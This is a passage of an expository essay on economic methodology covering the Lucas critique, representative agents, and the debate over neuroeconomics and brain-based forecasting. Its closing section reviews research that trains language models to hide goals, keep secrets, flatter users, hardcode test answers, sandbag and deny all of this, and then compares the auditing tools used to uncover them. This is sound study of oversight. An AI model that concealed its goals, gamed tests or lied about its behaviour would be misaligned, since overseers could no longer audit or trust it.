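Economists first responded by revising the curve. In *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, Hall and Sargent (2017) write that the immediate effect of the address was to add an adaptive term, which lets expectations follow past experience, much as in the table above.

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued in 1976 that the trouble went well beyond the Phillips curve. The large forecasting models of the time described the economy with equations of the form

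*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ).

Here *y* is the state of the economy, *x* includes the government's policy, and *ε* is a random shock. Economists estimated the numbers in *θ* from past data. To compare two policies, they put different values of *x* into the model and kept *θ* the same.

Lucas objected that *θ* summarizes how people make decisions, and that people decide partly by what they expect the government to do. When the policy changes, their decisions change and so does *θ*. Estimates that were accurate for the old policy may therefore be wrong for the new one. This is the Lucas critique. In the example above, the intercept of the old Phillips curve stays at 7 only while people have reason to expect 2 percent inflation.

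Lucas granted that the models forecast well in the short run. He thought this success was no evidence that they could be used to evaluate policies, partly because of how forecasters achieved it. The forecasters ignored data from before 1947 and re-estimated their equations often. If an equation had recently been predicting too high, they lowered its intercept by the average error.

An economist who corrected the old Phillips curve in this way would do fairly well in our example. After underpredicting inflation by 2 points in the second year, he would raise his intercept from 7 to 9, and he would be only 2 points out again in the third. But suppose a minister asks him after the third year what inflation will be if unemployment stays at 3 percent for another ten years. He will say 8 percent, but the equation gives 28. Because his yearly forecasts were only 2 points out, the minister would have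 no reason to expect an error that large.

This is Hausman's point about using a theory in new circumstances, and economists had used cars to illustrate it long before he did. Kevin Hoover, in a chapter reprinted in Hausman's anthology, traces Lucas's argument back to Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1944 considered how far a driver must open the throttle to reach a given speed. On a flat track under uniform conditions, the relation between throttle and speed may be very precise, but it will almost certainly stop holding if the car leaves the track or the engine goes out of tune. The laws of friction and thermodynamics hold even then. Haavelmo wanted economists to look for comparably robust relations, though he thought robustness was a matter of degree.

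The Lucas critique implies that a relation may change under a new policy, but not by how much, and some relations may barely change. Goutsmedt and colleagues report that official institutions, including the French Treasury, still use models that ignore the critique. To know whether the omission matters for a particular policy, an economist at the Treasury would need evidence about how people respond to that policy.

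### One consumer for the whole economy

Many economists concluded that models of the whole economy need microfoundations, meaning they should derive inflation and unemployment from the decisions of individual people and firms. Picchio thinks this requirement is incompatible with the relevance criterion. If only data on inflation and unemployment could count for or against such a model, economists would have no reason to care whether it described individual decisions correctly. He suggests that evidence about the brain might be relevant to economics in a similar way.

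But the individuals in the new models were not much like real people. Since nobody can model millions of households separately, economists usually modeled a single "representative agent" who earns and spends the whole national income. They also gave this agent rational expectations, which means he forecasts as if he knew the model of the economy and makes only random errors.

In another chapter of the anthology, Hoover uses an example with two consumers to show why one agent cannot generally represent many. Suppose each consumer gets satisfaction log *c*₁ + *α* log *c*₂ from quantities *c*₁ and *c*₂ of two goods, where *α* measures how much he cares about the second good. The first good costs $1 a unit. A consumer with income *y* then spends *y*/(1 + *α*) on it.

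Suppose Ann has an *α* of 1, Bob has an *α* of 3, and each has $100. Ann spends $50 on the first good and Bob spends $25, for a total of $75. We can invent a representative agent with an income of $200 who also spends $75. If a tax then moves $50 from Bob to Ann, she spends $75 and he spends $12.50, for a total of $87.50. The representative agent still spends $75, because total income has not changed.

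The one-agent model therefore fails when a policy redistributes income, the kind of failure microfoundations were supposed to prevent. One agent is enough if people all have the same tastes and, as these consumers do, divide their spending in the same proportions when they become richer. Hoover compares the method to studying a gas as though it were one enormous molecule. He concludes that a representative-agent model may still be useful, but that economists will have to judge its usefulness by its empirical success and cannot claim that it is better founded than the models it replaced.

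Assuming rational expectations also led to poor predictions. Suppose inflation has reached 8 percent and the central bank announces that it will bring it down to 2 percent. If everyone believes the bank and expects 2 percent, in our equation inflation falls at once and unemployment stays at 5 percent. If people instead expect last year's rate, the same reduction takes three years with unemployment at 7 percent. Mankiw and Reis describe a related result by the economist Laurence Ball, who showed in 1994 that a popular model with forward-looking firms implied a boom whenever a central bank announced such a reduction, although such booms almost never happen.

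Friedman had not assumed rational expectations, and his estimate of two to five years suggests that he thought people adjust slowly. Hoover says he guesses future interest rates by averaging past ones when he saves for his daughters' education. So economists had looked under the hood, found that expectations were missing, and added an unrealistic assumption about them. We can know that an assumption is false without knowing which replacement will predict better.

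### Asking people what they expect

Lawrence Klein, whose early forecasting model was one of Lucas's targets, wanted economists to study empirically how people form expectations. Many now do. Mankiw and Reis, who had worked with data on expectations themselves, describe surveys that repeatedly ask the same people what inflation they expect. Researchers can use these to see how much people disagree, how often they change their minds, and whether the accuracy of their forecasts varies with age or income. If everyone had rational expectations and the same information, they would all give the same answer. In 2018 Mankiw and Reis saw no consensus on which theory should replace rational expectations.

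Economists later repeated some of the history of the Phillips curve. In the early 2000s, they made their models fit better by assuming that firms partly raise prices in line with past inflation. One such model fit four decades of American data reasonably well. In 2005 Ball, Mankiw and Reis warned that expectations would adjust if policy changed and that the relation might then break down. Mankiw and Reis report that the curve did shift over the following decade, which they count as another vindication of Friedman. However, they are judging their own warning, and a fair record should also include warnings about models that went on working.

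Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko used survey answers to address one of these shifts. After the 2008 financial crisis, American unemployment was so high that standard Phillips curves implied a large and lasting fall in inflation, which did not happen. In 2015 they pointed out that households had come to expect more inflation between 2009 and 2011, as oil prices rose, and presented evidence that firms' expectations resembled those of households. An ordinary Phillips curve that included household expectations could account for what had happened. Hausman had said that examining a theory's assumptions would help in this way when the theory broke down, though here the explanation came after the outcome was known.

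The inflation that began in 2021 allows a rough comparison. American consumer prices rose by 9.1 percent in the year to June 2022 and by 3.0 percent in the following year, while unemployment was 3.6 percent at both dates. If people had expected the previous year's rate to continue, our equation would have given a forecast of 10.5 percent for the second year. But households surveyed by the University of Michigan in June 2022 expected prices to rise by about 5.3 percent over the next year. Using that figure lowers the forecast to 6.7 percent.

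Using the survey roughly halves the error, from 7.5 points to 3.7. The rest must have another cause, such as the easing of pandemic shortages or a natural rate other than 5 percent. One year cannot show that surveys generally improve forecasts, but an economist in June 2022 could have made this correction without waiting to see how prices changed.

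## Whether brain data can count against economic models

In 2008 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that brain data cannot refute economic models because the models make no claims about the brain. Their essay, "The Case for Mindless Economics," replied to neuroeconomists, who measure brain activity while people make decisions and hope to use the results to improve economic theory. People's expectations about prices, by contrast, bear on a Phillips curve because the curve depends on them.

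### Models that mention only choices

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in the essay:

- Economists should test their theories only against evidence about what people choose.
- A theory means no more than what it implies about choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.
- A theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximization of some quantity.

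The second claim is the reason brain data cannot refute a model. When economists say that a consumer maximizes utility, they are summarizing his choices, not describing a calculation in his head. Suppose he takes coffee over tea, tea over water, and coffee over water. An economist can assign 3 to coffee, 2 to tea and 1 to water, and say that he always picks the available drink with the highest number. The numbers 100, 7 and 2 would work just as well. A neuroscientist who finds no such numbers in the consumer's brain has therefore not contradicted the economist.

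Harrison and Ross's *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics* (2010) describes the rule as allowing variables that affect what people choose, such as interest rates, but not variables that describe how they choose. Gul and Pesendorfer let psychology inspire an economist's hypotheses, roughly the role Friedman gave to questionnaires.

They exclude the evidence for a different reason, however. Friedman admitted that the theory of the firm contains false statements about managers and held that this did not matter, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer deny that a theory of choice contains any statements about the brain. Such a theory cannot have false implications about the brain, so they avoid Hausman's complaint that theories with false implications succeed only narrowly. They are also more permissive than the relevance criterion in one respect, because they would let an economist who wants to predict market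 prices test his theory on individuals' choices in a laboratory, including those of people who took the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

### Evidence about what a theory leaves out

Bryan Caplan, in *A Verdict on Mindless Economics*, accepts the principle that Gul and Pesendorfer rely on but not how they use it. The principle is that a result in one field cannot contradict a result in another if the two fields are about entirely different things. A study of cats, for example, cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers.

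Brains produce choices, so brain data can cast doubt on an economic model's predictions about choices even if the model makes no claims about the brain. Suppose the seller of a used car promises only that it will start every morning. A badly corroded battery wouldn't contradict that promise, but a buyer who found one would learn that the car may not start.

Brain data can also lower confidence in an economic model's forecast. Suppose a model predicts that a 50-cent tax added at the register will reduce cigarette sales as much as a 50-cent rise in the shelf price. The model makes no claim about attention, but researchers track shoppers' eyes and brain responses and find that the shoppers hardly notice the tax. If this finding is four times as probable when the forecast is wrong as when it is right, an economist who had put the odds of a correct forecast at 4 to 1 should now think the forecast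 is as likely to be wrong as right.

Brain data can therefore give reason to doubt a model's predictions without contradicting the model. Gul and Pesendorfer's best reply is that the brain rarely makes a difference to the things economists predict.

According to Harrison and Ross, Gul and Pesendorfer believe that economists' generalizations about incentives and choices are not sensitive to differences in psychological processes. This is a factual claim, and it is sometimes true. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated markets in which traders bid at random, except that no seller would accept less than his cost and no buyer would pay more than the good was worth to him. These markets were about as efficient as markets of human traders. The efficiency came mostly from the rules of trading, so scanning the human traders' brains would have added little to a forecast of it.

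Harrison and Ross object that Gul and Pesendorfer write as if they knew before doing any research that every case was like this. When people weigh money now against money later, they might at one extreme differ at random, and anyone who departed from a common rate of interest would lose money in the market, so psychology would be noise. At the other extreme, everyone might make the same systematic mistakes, and markets would not correct them. Harrison and Ross report that studies have rejected hypotheses close to both extremes, and that the best models of such choices include a few psychological variables.

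### Whether preferences are real

Dietrich and List reject the claim that a theory means only what it implies about choices. They compare economics with archaeology, where the evidence is old pots and pans but the theories are about how people lived. Physicists likewise infer electrons from the trails they leave. In the same way, an economist may observe only that Franz bought a cappuccino and explain it by his desire for coffee and his belief that the café sold it. Dietrich and List hold that such desires and beliefs are real, a view they call mentalism. Behaviorism is their name for the opposing view, that talk of preferences only redescribes behavior.

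If mentalism is right, economic models make claims about the mind, and researchers can test those claims with evidence other than choices. Dietrich and List add that no science is limited to a fixed set of evidence. Biologists, for example, started using microscopes even though earlier biologists had worked without them.

But mentalism does not imply that economists should study brains. Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists should not reduce the theory of choice to physiology. They distinguish the mind from the brain, much as a programmer distinguishes a program from the machine it runs on. Two banks may run the same program on different computers, and an auditor who wants to know how it calculates interest will read the code rather than measure voltages. Dietrich and List think brain data could still be relevant evidence, but the theory would remain about beliefs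 and desires.

Hausman's *Mindless or mindful economics* (2008) assessed the dispute in the same volume as Gul and Pesendorfer's essay, and Dietrich and List note that he shares some of their criticisms. They also discuss his 1998 argument that the beliefs and preferences in economic models are part of commonsense reality, like tables and chairs, rather than hidden entities like electrons, because they do the same job in economics as in everyday explanations. Dietrich and List agree that beliefs and preferences are real but think that convincing a skeptic takes a further argument. If Hausman is right, an economist can often look under the hood by asking people what they wanted, which costs much less than scanning their brains.

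Economists may already depend on evidence other than choices. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Burkhard Schipper argues that standard economics makes meaningful use of such evidence, because its theories have content that no general procedure for observing choices can reveal.

### What Camerer expects from the brain

Camerer, a practicing neuroeconomist, replied to Gul and Pesendorfer in *The case for mindful economics*. He found two arguments in their essay. The first was that existing theory is flexible enough to describe most psychological findings in terms of preferences, beliefs and constraints. He thought this argument was worth discussing and often true. The second relied on a definition of economics that excluded the brain, and he saw no point in debating a definition. In his view, the goals of economics were to predict important choices and assess how policies affect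 people's welfare.

Past choices are a poor guide to demand for products unlike anything people have bought before. Camerer's examples include new gadgets and genetically engineered foods. Regulators deciding whether to allow such a product need to forecast how much people will buy. Camerer thought it conceivable that a model of the brain could predict demand better than comparisons with older products.

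Camerer also hoped that brain data would help economists choose among theories. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever color wins, although no single estimate of the second urn's contents could justify both preferences. Daniel Ellsberg made this pattern famous, and Camerer counted about a dozen theories that explain it. Economists could test what each theory implies about stock prices or contracts, but this takes a great deal of work. Camerer proposed saving much of that work by giving more credit to theories that also fit what we know of the brain.

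His best example of a successful prediction concerns the same aversion to unknown odds. He and his colleagues estimated its strength from people's bets and measured their brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of nerve cell activity. People with a weaker aversion had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes. The researchers extended this relation to zero activity and predicted that patients with damage to the region would behave as if their aversion parameter were 0.85. The patients' bets later gave a value of 0.82.

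The researchers made that prediction about one group's choices using another group's brain data, so they did not simply fit a curve to data they already had. But we cannot tell how impressive the match is without knowing how much the parameter varies from person to person, since a guess based on the average might have been just as close. Anyone who only wanted to know how these patients would bet could also have offered them the bets, as the researchers eventually did.

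### Bernheim's direct map

Douglas Bernheim took a position between the two camps. Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, describes a person's choice *y* as depending on circumstances that economists usually observe, *x*, such as price, income and age, and on everything else, *ω*, including the state of his brain beforehand:

*y* = *f*(*x*, *ω*).

A neuroeconomist wants to know what happens inside *f*. Circumstances produce brain activity, *z* = *Z*(*x*, *ω*), and brain activity together with the circumstances produces the choice, *y* = *Y*(*z*, *x*, *ω*). Putting the two steps together gives

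*f*(*x*, *ω*) = *Y*(*Z*(*x*, *ω*), *x*, *ω*).

Most economists want the distribution of choices in given circumstances, which Bernheim writes as *η*(· | *x*), and do not need to predict a particular person's choice. For example, *η* might give the percentage of smokers who buy fewer than four packs a week when a pack costs $3. An economist can estimate this from sales records and treat *ω* as noise, without learning anything about *Z* or *Y*.

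In an invented example, a smoker's brain responds to a pack priced at *p* dollars with a craving of strength 20 − 4*p*. The number of packs he buys each week is half that strength, or 10 − 2*p*. An economist who sees him buy 6 packs at $2, 5 at $2.50 and 4 at $3 can work out the formula for his purchases without knowing anything about his cravings.

Bernheim adds that the difference between two accounts of the brain matters to such an economist only if they imply different distributions of choices. If they do, the economist can hope to tell them apart by observing choices. Suppose a rival account agrees with the first at prices up to $3.50 but includes a habit that keeps the smoker from ever buying fewer than 3 packs. At $4.50, the first account predicts 1 pack and the rival predicts 3. An economist can decide between them by looking at sales at $4.50, if any shop has ever charged that much.

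Brain data might help with this condition. Bernheim points out that the ordinary data economists need are sometimes unavailable and rarely come from ideal conditions. For example, nobody may have charged $4.50, or the only cities that have may be ones where few people smoked to begin with, so their sales are a poor guide to other cities. In either case, the direct map from circumstances to choices exists, but an economist cannot estimate it reliably from the available records.

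Brain data could also improve predictions about individuals. Two smokers of the same age and income may respond very differently to the same price, and a scan might show which of them will pay it. A doctor might need to know this, though finance ministries seldom do.

Bernheim was not persuaded by general appeals to open black boxes. Camerer had compared neuroeconomics to the modern theory of the firm, which looks at contracts between owners, managers and workers rather than treating the firm as a single agent. Bernheim replied that economists look inside firms because people exchange with one another there, which does not happen inside a mind. He added that economists have never felt the need to master the physics and engineering of production, although they could have. He also compared the mind to a Russian doll, since every account of a process contains smaller processes it does not explain,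 and asked whether good economics requires string theory. He wanted neuroeconomists to name an economic question and show how brain data might help answer it.

### Responses recorded without a choice

Bernheim and Camerer later worked together on such a case. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) asked whether researchers can infer what people would choose from their brain responses when they are not choosing anything. They related these responses to actual choices, then used the relation to predict choices among new items and by new groups of people. They concluded that the predictions were accurate enough to show the method was feasible.

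The method is meant for cases where nobody can observe the choice, but the researchers still needed other choices to learn what the brain responses meant, just as a buyer needs the records of other cars to judge a mechanic. The relation between brain activity and choices may hold for familiar goods but not for a good unlike any of them, and Camerer most wanted help with goods of that kind.

A method can also be feasible without being useful. A company can describe a product it cannot yet sell and ask people whether they would buy it. Using a scanner is justified only if brain responses predict purchases better than those answers do, and researchers can check this by studying real markets.

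### Song sales

*A neural predictor of cultural popularity* (Berns and Moore, 2011) used data from an experiment with teenagers. In late 2006, the researchers had downloaded 120 songs by unsigned or little-known artists from MySpace, a social network where musicians posted their work. Each participant lay in a scanner and listened to 15-second clips of 60 songs from their three favorite genres, then rated each song from one to five stars. To encourage honest ratings, the researchers gave each participant a CD of their top-rated songs. They obtained usable scans from 27 of the 32 participants, aged 12 to 17.

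In 2010 they found sales figures for 87 of the songs. They focused on brain regions whose activity rose with a song's average rating, having identified these regions without using the sales data. Activity in one of them, the nucleus accumbens, a small region associated with reward, had a correlation of 0.32 with the logarithm of sales. The average rating had a correlation of only 0.11, which could easily be due to chance.

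| Predictor of a song's sales | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the nucleus accumbens | 0.32 | 10% |
| How much the teenagers liked the song | 0.11 | 1% |
| How familiar it seemed to them | 0.11 | 1% |

The result is evidence that brain activity predicts sales, but weaker evidence that it predicts them better than liking ratings do. With 87 songs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation with sales is about 0.12 to 0.50 for brain activity and about −0.10 to 0.31 for liking ratings. The intervals overlap, so the difference between the two predictors could be much smaller than it looks. When the researchers removed one unusual song, the correlation between brain activity and sales fell to 0.27.

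Berns and Moore also tried to separate hits from other songs. With a hit defined as a song that sells at least 15,000 copies, their model correctly classified 80 percent of the non-hits but only 30 percent of the hits. It labeled the other 20 percent of the non-hits as hits, so a "hit" label had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (30/20), far worse than our mechanic's 9. The researchers had also fitted the model to the same songs it was classifying, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is.

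A record company would have cheaper data than the ratings, such as play counts. Berns and Moore recorded how many times each song had been played on MySpace by the day they downloaded it. But they mainly compared brain activity with the teenagers' own ratings, so their main comparison doesn't show whether the scans add any information beyond the play counts. The sales figures also start from each song's release, so some of the sales may have come before the scans.

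The researchers suggested that better questions might have predicted sales better. Asking a teenager to choose between songs, for example, might reveal more than asking for a star rating. They described the brain responses as only "modestly predictive" of what the population would buy, and thought brain imaging could add to ordinary market research rather than replace it.

### What a scan measures

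Harrison and Ross think many neuroeconomists treat fMRI results as direct observations, when they are the products of a long chain of statistical estimates. Researchers estimate activity at each place in a brain, adjust brains of different shapes to a common template, and combine the results. Each step introduces errors, but researchers often treat its results as exact in the next step, so the final figure looks more precise than it is. Harrison calls this "MacGyver econometrics," after the television hero who builds gadgets from whatever is at hand.

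In the song study, for example, each song's figure was an average over as few as 3 teenagers' scans or as many as 23, and an average over 3 people is much less reliable than one over 23. Random errors of this kind would usually hide a correlation with sales rather than create one, so they do not account for the finding, but they make its exact size less certain.

Another of their criticisms concerns reverse inference, which means inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region. One team, for instance, took activity in part of the striatum as a sign that people enjoy punishing strangers who have behaved unfairly. But the same region is active in many other circumstances. Suppose a region is active in 80 percent of tasks that people enjoy and in 40 percent of those they don't. Activity there only doubles the odds that a person is enjoying the task, which is weak support for a theory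 of why people punish.

A forecaster can avoid this problem because he needs to know only that activity in the nucleus accumbens correlates with sales, not what the region does. But then he is using the scanner like Hausman's barometer, and he has little idea when the correlation will stop holding.

Harrison and Ross also cite experiments by Yevgeniy Sirotin and Aniruddha Das, who measured blood flow and nerve activity separately in monkeys. Blood sometimes flowed to a region in anticipation of an event that never came. Since fMRI tracks blood, researchers using it could mistake expectation for a response. This is a serious problem for studies of what a person feels at a particular moment, but it seems less serious for the song study, where the clips came in random order, so nobody could anticipate the next song.

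### Thirty scans or a larger survey

A single small study might have found its correlation by luck, so a repeated result is stronger evidence. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, studied crowdfunding, in which people raise money for a project from the public online. Thirty participants in a scanner decided which projects to fund. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted each participant's own decisions. Only activity in the nucleus accumbens also forecast how the projects fared on the Internet weeks later, which the participants' decisions did not. Genevsky and colleagues found the same pattern in a second study.

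Part of what goes into a decision can predict a market better than the decision itself. Suppose students in a scanner are excited by a project but turn it down because they are short of money, while richer people online feel the same excitement and pay. The students' excitement then predicts the market better than their choices do. In a newer study, according to PsyPost's *Neuroforecasting new research shows brain activity can predict crowd preferences*, activity in the nucleus accumbens consistently predicted market choices even where forecasts from behavior did poorly, as they can when a sample is small or unlike the public.

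These comparisons use the same people for both forecasts, which is the right way to learn whether the brain contains information that a person's behavior does not. But a company choosing between scans and surveys needs to compare how well each forecasts for the same money. If half the public would fund a project, the share in a random sample of 30 will typically miss by about 9 percentage points. Suppose one scan costs as much as questioning 20 people. For the price of scanning 30 people, the company could survey 600, and its typical error would fall to 2 points. If 30 people's choices fail to forecast a market, that is weak evidence that 600 people's choices would fail too. A larger survey doesn't help, however, if it reaches the wrong people or if people cannot report what will lead them to buy.

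A forecaster can also use both kinds of evidence, but he should then ask how much the scan adds to what people have told him. Camerer cites a 2007 experiment by Brian Knutson and others in which adding brain activity to stated preferences improved predictions of what people bought, though he calls the improvement modest. Harrison and Ross complain that Knutson and his coauthors concluded from 26 subjects that economists had been wrong about how consumers weigh costs. The data could support a modest improvement in prediction without supporting that conclusion.

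The successes also come from a narrow range of decisions. Genevsky (2017), in *Can neuroforecasting predict market behaviour?*, writes that the method seems to work for comparing good things, such as movies and cookies. Other brain regions may matter when the options are unpleasant, arouse less emotion or require people to think about probabilities. Many choices that interest economists, such as how much to save or which insurance to buy, are of this kind.

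The neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa expects that if brain research contributes to economics, it will do so by improving psychology first. In the University of Michigan's *Brain activity predicts crowdfunding outcomes better than self-reports* (2017), Carolyn Yoon, who co-wrote the crowdfunding study, described one way this could happen. She said a better understanding of the brain could help researchers design better "paper and pencil" measures. If scans showed that people's first excitement predicts how a market behaves and their final decision does not, a company could look for a question that measures that excitement and ask it of 600 people without scanning them.

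## Language models trained to hide a goal

The blog series *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) applied Hausman's used-car argument to machine learning, which produces programs that learn to make predictions from data. Engineers often judge such a program by its accuracy on data like the data it learned from, much as Friedman judged a theory by its predictions. The series suggested that Hausman's reply would make sense to anyone who has seen such a program behave strangely on unusual inputs. Its example was choosing a decision tree over a fitted curve because the curve may reach extreme values in some directions.

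Suppose an analyst fits a curve to the prices of cars up to ten years old and gets 20 − 3*a* + 0.15*a*², where *a* is the car's age and the price is in thousands of dollars. The formula gives a sensible $5,000 for a ten-year-old car, but $20,000 for a twenty-year-old one, the same as for a new car. A decision tree sorts cars into groups and predicts each group's average price, so it would put the twenty-year-old car in the oldest group and predict about $5,000. The two models could be equally accurate for cars up to ten years old, but anyone who reads the formula can see that it will fail for older ones.

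Nobody can read a large language model this way. Researchers need tools to interpret it, and then a reason to trust the tools. *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* calls this problem a regress and presents it as an argument for using only models people can understand directly, when such models are available. No such substitute exists for a large language model, so researchers have to trust the tools as they would a mechanic, based on a record of correct verdicts.

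### What there is to inspect

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted during training and then stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from the weights and the text so far, in a series of steps called layers. The weights are like the parts of an engine, and the activations are like the movements of those parts while the engine runs.

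Neuroscientists using fMRI have to estimate brain activity from blood flow, but researchers with access to a language model can record every activation exactly. The difficulty is that each token produces thousands of numbers with no labels. Researchers use several tools to interpret them:

- **A probe** detects one thing that researchers have chosen in advance. To build a probe for false statements, they collect activations from true and false statements and find a weighted sum of the numbers that separates the two.
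- **A sparse autoencoder** doesn't need a target chosen in advance. It is a second network that breaks activations down into a few "features" from a large collection. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.
- **The logit lens** converts activations from a middle layer into the tokens that the model would predict if it stopped there.
- **An activation oracle** is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about activations.

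An AI model's motivation is whatever inside it explains which outcomes its behavior tends towards across situations. The term does not imply that the model has feelings. Suppose two models praise every essay users show them. One tends towards whatever pleases the user, and the other towards whatever earned high scores in training. They may behave alike until a user asks for harsh criticism, so a researcher could not distinguish them by reading a long record of praised essays, but might by looking inside them.

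### Why researchers plant goals

Researchers can't easily build a record of correct verdicts on ordinary language models, because usually nobody knows the true cause of the models' behavior. They therefore train a model to have a particular goal, secret or habit, and ask an auditor who hasn't been told what it is to find it. They call the trained model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study. Because they know the right answer, they can count how often each auditing method finds it.

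In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden goal of pleasing its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training. A model with this goal might pad its answers if the reward model favored long ones, even when a user wanted a short one. They planted the goal using documents that described the behavior, and also trained the model to conceal the goal.

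*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams examined the model without knowing its goal, and three discovered the goal. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the success to inspecting sparse autoencoder features, but notes that this was one of several techniques. Marks and colleagues also introduced a purely behavioral technique, in which the auditor has the model write the user's side of a conversation. They thought that training a model to keep a secret might mainly affect what it writes as the assistant.

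The experiment showed that people can find a hidden goal, but the overall result does not show how much access to the model's internals helped. Measuring that would require auditors who differ only in whether they can read the activations. They would need equal access to the training data, since someone who can search documents describing the goal may find it without talking to the model or inspecting it. The sample of four teams was also very small. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent, and the same people cannot repeat the search once they know the answer. Later researchers used language models as auditors because they can start afresh as many times as the experiment requires.

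### Secrets that a model denies knowing

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared methods on three kinds of model:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold," without using the word.
- One follows an encoded instruction, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing what it says.
- One gives advice suited to a man, or to a woman, while denying that it knows the user's gender.

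A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret. In ordinary conversations, where the answers often contained clues, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most comparisons. The tools helped little or not at all when the researchers applied them to the original model, which had not learned the secret, so they were detecting something that the training had added.

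The researchers also asked the models directly for their secrets, and behavioral methods did best on these questions. In one method, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is," and let the model continue. This method and the one that has the model write the user's side both succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Internals-based methods also improved on the auditor's unaided guesses, but by less. No method worked well on the secret word, although the behavioral ones improved when the researchers asked for it in another language.

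Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and the secret may then not appear in the activations at all. Similarly, a mechanic cannot hear a worn fan that is switched off.

In an earlier draft of the study, internals-based methods looked much better at finding the secret word. That result was partly a side effect of how the researchers had planted the secret. They had trained each model almost entirely on conversations related to its secret, which biased its activations towards that secret. To prevent this, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

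### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

Sheshadri and colleagues tested more methods on a larger set of models. They chose 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations, and subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained models to have each behavior, using either example conversations or documents describing it, and then used one of two kinds of training to make the models less likely to admit to it. This gave them 56 models. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. It could always converse with the model, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

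| Extra tool | Type of evidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Behavioral | 35.5% |
| Continuing a text outside any conversation, with help | Behavioral | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with help | Behavioral | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor begins, with help | Behavioral | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without help | Behavioral | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from an automated behavior test | Behavioral | 30.9% |
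| Adjusting activations towards honesty | Internals-based | 22.3% |

The help came from another language model, which wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without that help, the tools were rarely of much use to the auditor. In two thirds of the trials that offered text continuation on its own, the auditor never used it.

Tools that examine a model's internals helped with some models and not others. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned the hidden behavior from documents and received the weaker training against admitting it. They made little difference on models that had learned it from example conversations instead. On models with the stronger training against admitting the behavior, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points.

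The best behavioral tools' high scores also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Text continuation with help found more than 80 percent of the behaviors planted with documents, probably because a model that has learned from documents tends to write similar ones when it continues a text. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either type beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor and colleagues, in which behavioral access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

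In individual cases, a tool could make a large difference. One model argued against regulating AI whenever a user brought up specific legislation. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 trials by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features about regulation and criticism of government led the auditor to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 trials with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two behavioral tools.

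Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools for examining the model's internals helped the auditor find this. But when the auditor had the model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favoritism in 15 of 16 trials on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

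A tool can also find the right clue without the auditor understanding it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about coding. The auditor made similar mistakes with behavioral evidence, such as concluding that a model was flattering the user after reading reports that the model grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation.

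The low scores may therefore partly reflect a weak auditor rather than weak tools. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that how researchers package a tool may matter less as auditors become more capable. For now, their results favor testing a model's behavior with many varied prompts, and give a developer reason to try inspecting its internals when those tests find nothing.

### Predicting a model's next decision

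Naming a model's hidden behavior doesn't show that an auditor can predict what the model will do. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested prediction directly in *Pando*. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, using a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car, and might approve only red cars with more than 200 horsepower.

The researchers taught some models to give the true reasons for their decisions, some to give false reasons, and some to give no reasons. An auditor saw ten cases with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, one other kind of information. The auditor inferred a rule, which another language model applied to 90 new cases.

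| Further information | Model gives no reasons | Model gives true reasons | Model gives false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| What the model wrote when asked for reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

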